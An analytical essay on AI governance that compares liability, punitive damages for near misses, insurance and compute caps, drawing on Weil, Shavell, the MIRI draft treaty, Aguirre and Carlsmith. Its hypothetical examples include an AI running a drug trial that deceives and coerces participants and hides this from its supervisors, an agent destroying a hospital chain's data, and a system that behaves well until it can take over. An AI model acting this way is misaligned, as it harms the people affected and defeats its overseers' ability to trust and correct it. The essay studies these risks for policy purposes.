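Economists were comparing liability with regulation long before frontier AI existed. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether that party will be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

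Liability has an advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do. This favors liability for AI, because developers know how they trained their models and employ many of the leading experts. But Weil concedes that even the leading developers don't really know how to build safe systems. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter a company that wrongly believes its system is safe, which was the case Barnes worried about.

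The chance of a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. A hospital notices when its records disappear, and a developer's logs may show which agent deleted them. But someone who falls ill in an epidemic is unlikely to be able to trace the virus to a chatbot's advice. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, gives the usual correction, which is for courts to multiply damages by four if injurers pay for only one harm in four.

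Administrative costs probably matter least for frontier AI. Liability can save money because courts act only after harm occurs, whereas regulators also have to inspect careful companies. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost, on average, a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. There are also few frontier developers, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with a single billion-dollar accident.

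In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is often best. The regulator sets a fairly modest standard, and the threat of liability leads the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. But if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm they might cause, liability adds nothing to regulation.

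### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose a developer tested its safeguards for ten days, as it had promised, and an agent then destroyed $1.2 billion worth of a hospital chain's data and equipment. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the chain would have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Lawyers and experts for each side would argue about whether ten days was enough. The court would then have to set the standard that legislators had left out, but only for this case and after the damage.

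Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Shavell explains that a court must calculate the best level of care to apply negligence properly, but only has to observe the harm under strict liability.

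Strict liability also gives companies more reason than negligence does to look for new precautions. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court would call reasonable, but its model still has an expected harm of $100 million, which $30 million of research would halve. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing even without the research, so it would have no liability to reduce. Under strict liability the research would cut its expected damages by $50 million. Weil thinks this matters for AI because the established precautions are not good enough, and he wants developers to delay a release if waiting for better methods would be safer.

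Under strict liability, a judge would still have to decide whether training or releasing a model is abnormally dangerous, which is far from obvious when so many people use chatbots for routine work. The victim would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. Several companies may have contributed to it, for instance if one trained the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third sold the product. Weil thinks the victim could sue all three, and in many states could collect the full damages from any company found liable.

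### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million, which is 1 percent of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

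A safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the company's expected liability by only $5 million, so a company that thought only about lawsuits would not buy it. Switching from negligence to strict liability doesn't change this, because the company still has only $10 billion to lose. Some AI developers are worth far more than that, but much of a company's market value comes from expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before the victims collected anything.

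Compulsory insurance would make more money available. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that the largest policies tend to be around $10 billion. That covers about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. A policy of this size would double the amount that victims could collect to $20 billion, which is only 2 percent of the harm.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a proposal for rival developers to jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, which a formula might approximate from its compute and AI revenue. Ten companies worth $10 billion each could then together pay up to $100 billion. They would also have a reason to watch one another, although a careless company could still lose only its own $10 billion.

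### Damages for near misses

Nobody can sue after human extinction, and courts might not function after a lesser catastrophe. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could have happened.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own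 loss.

Weil's general formula, which he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the punitive damages *S* for one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate for. *C*ₚ is this plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected to cause. The first fraction divides *N* among the plaintiffs so that the company's expected payments add up to *N*.

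The second fraction directs more of the money to accidents that resemble the catastrophe. *E*ₚ measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*ₐ is the average for all compensable injuries. If a precaution that halved the injuries would also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1; if it would reduce that risk by only 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2. Someone harmed by an AI system that deceived its supervisors might receive five times as much as someone equally injured by an ordinary software error. Without this fraction, a company could avoid the damages by fixing harmless-looking faults and leaving the dangerous ones.

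Weil's clinical trial example leaves out the chance that no such accident happens. If the accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a company facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the $2 billion risk. The formula allows for this, because *C*ₜ is the harm expected beforehand. But Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done, which gives the right answer only if that harm was nearly certain.

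The need for larger awards brings back the solvency problem. The table uses the earlier example of a company worth $10 billion whose model creates an expected harm of $1 billion.

| Arrangement | Chance of paying | Most that victims can collect | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays after the catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| The company also has a $10 billion policy | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |
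| Ten such companies cover one another | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| The company pays after a near miss that is fairly likely | 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| The company pays after a near miss that is unlikely | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $100 million |

Near-miss damages can therefore do much more than ordinary liability, but only if warning accidents are common. In this example, they would have to be about 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly without such accidents, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be absent. Yudkowsky's scenario would be the worst case, because the courts would have no earlier accident to punish if a system behaved well until it could take over.

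American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

### The risk estimate

Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that liability does not require the state to determine expected harm, since injurers pay for the harm that occurs. A tax on risk would require the state to estimate it. Near-miss damages would too, because they depend on the expected harm from an event that didn't happen, so they give up much of what made liability attractive.

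Weil suggests estimating *N* with model evaluations and mentions METR and Apollo Research as organizations that could help. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, then the chance that it would if it could. Safety cases for capable models still lack the second estimate.

Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on some estimate of that risk. He argues that a jury will know more than a regulator did because the system has already failed in a particular way. He also thinks juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. If half of juries put a $2 billion risk at $1 billion and the other half put it at $3 billion, a developer still expects to pay the right amount on average.

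This is a fair reply, and it shows that damages can work with a cruder test than a license would need. But the errors may well consistently make damages too low. American federal judges can exclude expert testimony they consider unreliable. If they excluded every estimate of catastrophic risk, juries would have no evidence for *N*, and plaintiffs would receive only ordinary compensation.

### Can insurers price it?

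Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. He calls this a hybrid of liability and ex ante regulation. The premium would make the developer pay for the risk from the day of release, even if its managers thought the model was harmless.

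For ordinary losses, this seems feasible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all kinds of AI harm seen so far. Insurers have also begun to sell specialized products. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That policy requires a test beforehand, and the tool it insures has a known job. Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from American business policies.

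Catastrophes are much harder to price. For a one-year, $10 billion policy, the premium has to be at least $10 million to cover the expected loss if the chance of a full claim that year is 1 in 1,000, but only $100,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Insurers usually narrow such a range with records of past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. Experience would correct mistakes very slowly. Even at the higher risk, there is a 95 percent chance of going 50 years without a claim, so an insurer that charged a tenth of the right price would probably look successful that whole time.

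Insurers would therefore need tests too, but they can use them more freely than a regulator can. An insurer can rely on its experts' judgment, charge extra for uncertainty or turn a customer away, and it usually doesn't have to defend its reasons in court. It can also make access to the model a condition of coverage. But a government that makes insurance compulsory gives private insurers a veto over new models, and their caution might reflect their own finances more than the danger to the public.

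*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for frontier AI developers modeled on those for the nuclear industry. Developers would be strictly liable for certain extreme events, and no one else could be held liable, which would reduce litigation. They would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability well above what they could pay on their own. The cap would make the risk insurable, but the public would bear any harm above it.

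Weil rejects this model for AI because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but don't know how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of liability. A cap with guaranteed insurance helps victims get paid, while unlimited liability gives developers a stronger reason to be careful, as long as they have enough money to pay damages.

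### From reasonable care to immunity

Lawmakers have mostly stayed closer to negligence than to Weil's proposal. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims get evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. Victims would still have had to show fault, for example by proving that the company had broken a duty in the AI Act. The directive therefore depended on the rules that standards bodies were still trying to make precise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

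The EU still has a revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. For a general-purpose model, that definition is about as vague as "reasonable care". The directive also compensates only individuals, so a patient injured in the attack on the hospital chain could claim but the chain could not.

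California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To decide whether a developer had done so, courts would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. This approach is practical when no standard exists, because a court can compare two plans without knowing what would make either model safe. But if every developer's plan were poor, an average one might pass. Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill concentrated on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

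American courts have not settled which rule applies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company that a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary of a model bill, still describes courts as unsure whether AI models are products.

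The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how responsibility is divided between developer and user.

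Members of Congress have proposed to clarify this. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The proposed AI LEAD Act would let individuals and attorneys general sue, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A Senate draft goes beyond liability by combining a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

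The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, comes closest to the first part of Weil's plan. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's summary sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer in the hospital example would have to pay, no matter how long it had tested the model.

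Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues on economic grounds that when courts make mistakes, lawsuits become unpredictable and can discourage useful innovation, so it may be better to set safety standards beforehand and shield companies that comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The argument for such protection is sound if compliance shows that a company has reduced the risk, but for frontier AI, that requires the same technical standard that liability was supposed to replace.

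The Illinois bill *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

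The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. If the developer in the hospital example had published the required documents and had not been reckless, it would probably owe the chain nothing for $1.2 billion of damage. If its agent had caused only $900 million of damage, the shield would not apply and the chain could sue under ordinary law.

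## Capping capability instead of certifying safety

Liability lets developers build any systems they like if they are prepared to pay for the harm they cause. A government that wants to prevent the worst outcomes but cannot test for safety can instead forbid AI systems above a certain level of capability. Nobody has to certify the systems above this capability cap, because nobody may build them, and the cap lets developers build systems below it without showing that they are safe.

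Supporters of a cap accept much of the old objection and make it their main argument for a cap. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that secrecy and agreements between companies could not save anyone without progress on alignment. Four of his colleagues at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) still believe that "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," and they include regulators and standards bodies in that. They conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments should stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely.

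The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that even if one company aligned its own AI, governments would still have to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. It adds that governments could apply the same rules to that company and, if they could keep enforcing them, would prevent an existential catastrophe without anyone solving alignment.

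An inspector who cannot tell whether a model is safe can still count the operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act uses this count mainly to set its scope, whereas a cap uses it to decide whether a training run is legal. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a training run that needs more is illegal, regardless of how safe the model would have been. The rule has a scope, a property, a test, a pass mark and a consequence, and an inspector can apply all of them without a definition of safety.

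### Three designs

The MIRI draft would bar anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 36 times the limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the portion after pre-training, about a fifth of the total, was eight times the limit on further training.

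For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty organization's staff. The run would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who would first check that it used only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so they add a legal presumption that any unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

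Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. Inspectors could use cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check that the owner had described them truthfully. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster would be of little use for illegal training.

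Arms control has used such numerical limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which left less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would have. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes much higher limits. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations. The total would include computation that other AI models used to prepare the training data, which would make distillation less useful for evading the cap. A second cap would limit a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s.

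In this plan, the chips would do much of the checking. A chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. If its signed reply arrives within two milliseconds of a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, since no signal travels faster than light. An authority could also license a small amount of computation at a time and switch a system off by withholding the next license.

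The third design is a public statement from October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, according to Scher and colleagues. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement sets no numerical limit, so an inspector could not enforce it as written. The MIRI researchers present their draft as one way to put such a ban into practice.

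| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Operations used in training | Total operations behind an output, and operations per second | Superintelligence itself |
| Level | 10²⁴ for new models; 10²³ for further training of existing ones | 10²⁷ in total; 10²⁰ per second | None stated |
| How to check it | Declared chip facilities, inspectors, approval of medium-sized runs | Company reports and security features in the chips | None stated |
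| Condition for lifting it | Possibly a record of solved alignment problems and agreement that the methods work, among others | Deep scientific understanding and an inclusive global discussion | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |

### How low is low enough?

A cap protects people only if the quantity it limits rises with the danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training, a dangerous model would already exist. They limit compute instead, which has the same weaknesses here as in any other threshold.

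The best evidence for the MIRI researchers' limit is that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and none had caused a catastrophe. This supports a rough inability argument for a whole class of models: if the larger ones could not cause a catastrophe, smaller ones made with the same methods probably can't either. The argument is weaker than a good test of a single model, but it doesn't require anyone to test every model. The researchers call their numbers best guesses, and they chose a low limit because they think one that is too high could be disastrous.

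Aguirre's cap had no such record, because 10²⁷ operations was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably won't stop AI powerful enough to disrupt civilization. He therefore adds strict liability and a licensing system. Developers of the most capable permitted systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before building them. For those systems, regulators would need the kind of standard Russell said was missing.

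The MIRI draft needs much less certification than Aguirre's plan and leaves the regulator with less to judge, but it would forbid more models, including many that do no great harm.

Neither limit on new training addresses dangerous models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models, as of August 2025, did not obviously seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is harder. A year later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its most serious rating for hacking. A training cap adopted now would leave Astra running, and an authority worried about Astra would have to forbid its use or judge its safeguards.

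### A limit that has to fall

Like a fixed compute threshold, a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could stay within the 10²⁴ limit and build a model that would originally have taken 81 times as many operations, or 8.1 × 10²⁵. To hold ability steady, the authority would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in nine days. A few years later, it would have to monitor consumer computers to enforce the limit, which the MIRI researchers don't think it should do.

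The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered facilities. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organizations. Medical AI and other specialized applications would remain legal. The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no way to make the cap last without doing so.

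Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, doubts that such research limits would hold. A secret team with a good idea is much harder to find than a data center, which needs a lot of power and equipment. In the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he estimates how quickly an illicit project could catch up while everyone else paused. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

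These dates are uncertain. The eight-month figure comes from the same 2024 study as MIRI's threefold yearly rate, and its 95 percent range runs from 5 to 14 months. Across that range, the project with a tenth of the computing power would need between about one and a half and almost four years. Progress could also slow under a cap, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a compute cap could probably work for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but he doubts it could work for decades. If he is right, whoever sets a cap also needs a plan for ending it.

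### What would end the prohibition

A permanent cap would need no exit condition, but someone would have to enforce it forever. A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* pointed out that this would take a society far more stable than any state has been. The post's author replied that the cap need not be permanent, and that companies should be free to create AGI if they could prove it was safe and beneficial. A regulator would then have to decide what counts as proof, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

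The fifteen articles in the MIRI draft contain no test for lifting the cap. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its executive council, initially the United States and China, can change the limits by consensus. The accompanying report suggests that before the cap is lifted, alignment researchers might need a record of several years of solving the problems they worked on, and experts might need to agree that those researchers' methods would work on superintelligence.

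Such a record would come mostly from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky's doubt about tests applies to it too. Even ten years of good behavior from every permitted model might not predict how a model able to escape human control would behave.

The requirement of scientific consensus has a similar problem. Suppose an authority surveyed 1,000 researchers and lifted the prohibition once 900 of them thought superintelligence would be safe. The threshold would be clear, but the 900 would need reasons for their answer. They could cite proofs, alignment evaluations or an understanding of what happens inside the network, but an inspector today doesn't have adequate evidence of any of these kinds. The authority would have passed the question of safety to the scientific community, and someone would have the awkward task of deciding who belongs to that community.

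Still, a cap makes a developer wait until someone shows that its model is safe, whereas without one the developer may usually go ahead until someone shows that the model is dangerous. In that respect, a cap resembles a law that requires proof of safety and exempts smaller models.

Carlsmith calls the two halves of the problem red-lighting (stopping dangerous development) and green-lighting (letting it go ahead once it is safe enough). Within one country, he would have developers submit safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight to a neutral third party. He thinks this is harder between rival countries, because a safety case may contain a developer's most valuable secrets and reviewers from a competing country could pass them on. Even with a good standard, it would therefore be hard to find a reviewer every side trusted to apply it.

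Carlsmith also argues against demanding formal proof or near-unanimous agreement before lifting a cap, because while humanity waits it faces other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. For illustration, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that danger, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If one counts only people alive today, about 0.75 percent of whom die each year, the delay has to lower the risk by more. He thinks either threshold would be easy to meet for at least a few years.

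This rule can give uncomfortable results. Suppose three years of research cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent, and then progress stopped for good. Further waiting would gain nothing, so the rule would favor building a system with a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe. A fixed limit of, say, one in a million would keep the cap in place. People can reasonably disagree about which is better, but Carlsmith's rule requires more information. Applying it means estimating both how dangerous the next system is and how fast the danger is falling, and nobody can yet measure the first well.

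### Learning while the limit holds

Evidence that any exit condition has been met has to come from research. In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that it would stop much of the useful work. They said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no system remotely like a general intelligence to study, and that a decade of theory and philosophical argument had produced little. Once researchers could experiment on language models, they found practical ways to make the models helpful and less harmful. The opponents expected a pause to send the field back to plausible speculation, without experiments to correct it.

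Some supporters of a pause answered that these methods only teach a model to play a nicer character. Others replied that if nobody can tell when it is safe to lift a cap, nobody can tell when it is safe to train the next, larger model either. On this view, the only extra evidence from continued scaling is that people have survived the models trained so far.

The first part of the second reply seems right, so the lack of a safety test cannot count only against the cap. The second part goes too far. By building stronger models, developers learned how often a model suspects it is being tested, and that a newer model can be far less likely to leave its sandbox than an older one. They could not have learned much of this from GPT-3. But they learned it after building each model, which is good enough only if the model's mistakes are survivable.

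How much a cap would hinder research also depends on its level. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could keep studying the models that existed when it took effect. They would still have plenty to learn from those models, because nobody can yet show that the models behave as well in use as they do in tests. If researchers solved that problem for Astra, they would still have to show that the solution worked for its successors, and at some point that might require a stronger model.

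The draft lets its technical body permit training runs above the cap for safety evaluations and other activities that its director considers safe. Even with the cap in force, then, the director would have to judge whether a model was safe before anyone had trained it. Officials would also have to separate alignment research from forbidden capability research, and the two overlap. Training on human ratings, for example, made language models better behaved and also much more useful.

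Carlsmith would use the extra time mainly for alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by other AI systems. A cap designed for that would have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to fairly capable models. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment. This would need fewer risky experiments on AI, but Carlsmith expects most versions of it to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks a compute cap can be relied on to last.

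Opponents also fear that if chips and ideas piled up during a pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended instead of progressing gradually. One alternative is a slowdown, in which developers would take five to ten years to make as much progress as they made in 2025. A slowdown would need no date for lifting the cap, but someone would still have to explain why that speed was safe. Carlsmith prefers a series of limits, like the steps in a company's safety framework, with a new decision at each level of capability. An authority could raise the cap a little at a time, which would make a sudden leap less likely. For each increase, it would need a new argument that the next models would be safe enough, and it would have to judge that argument before anyone had trained them.
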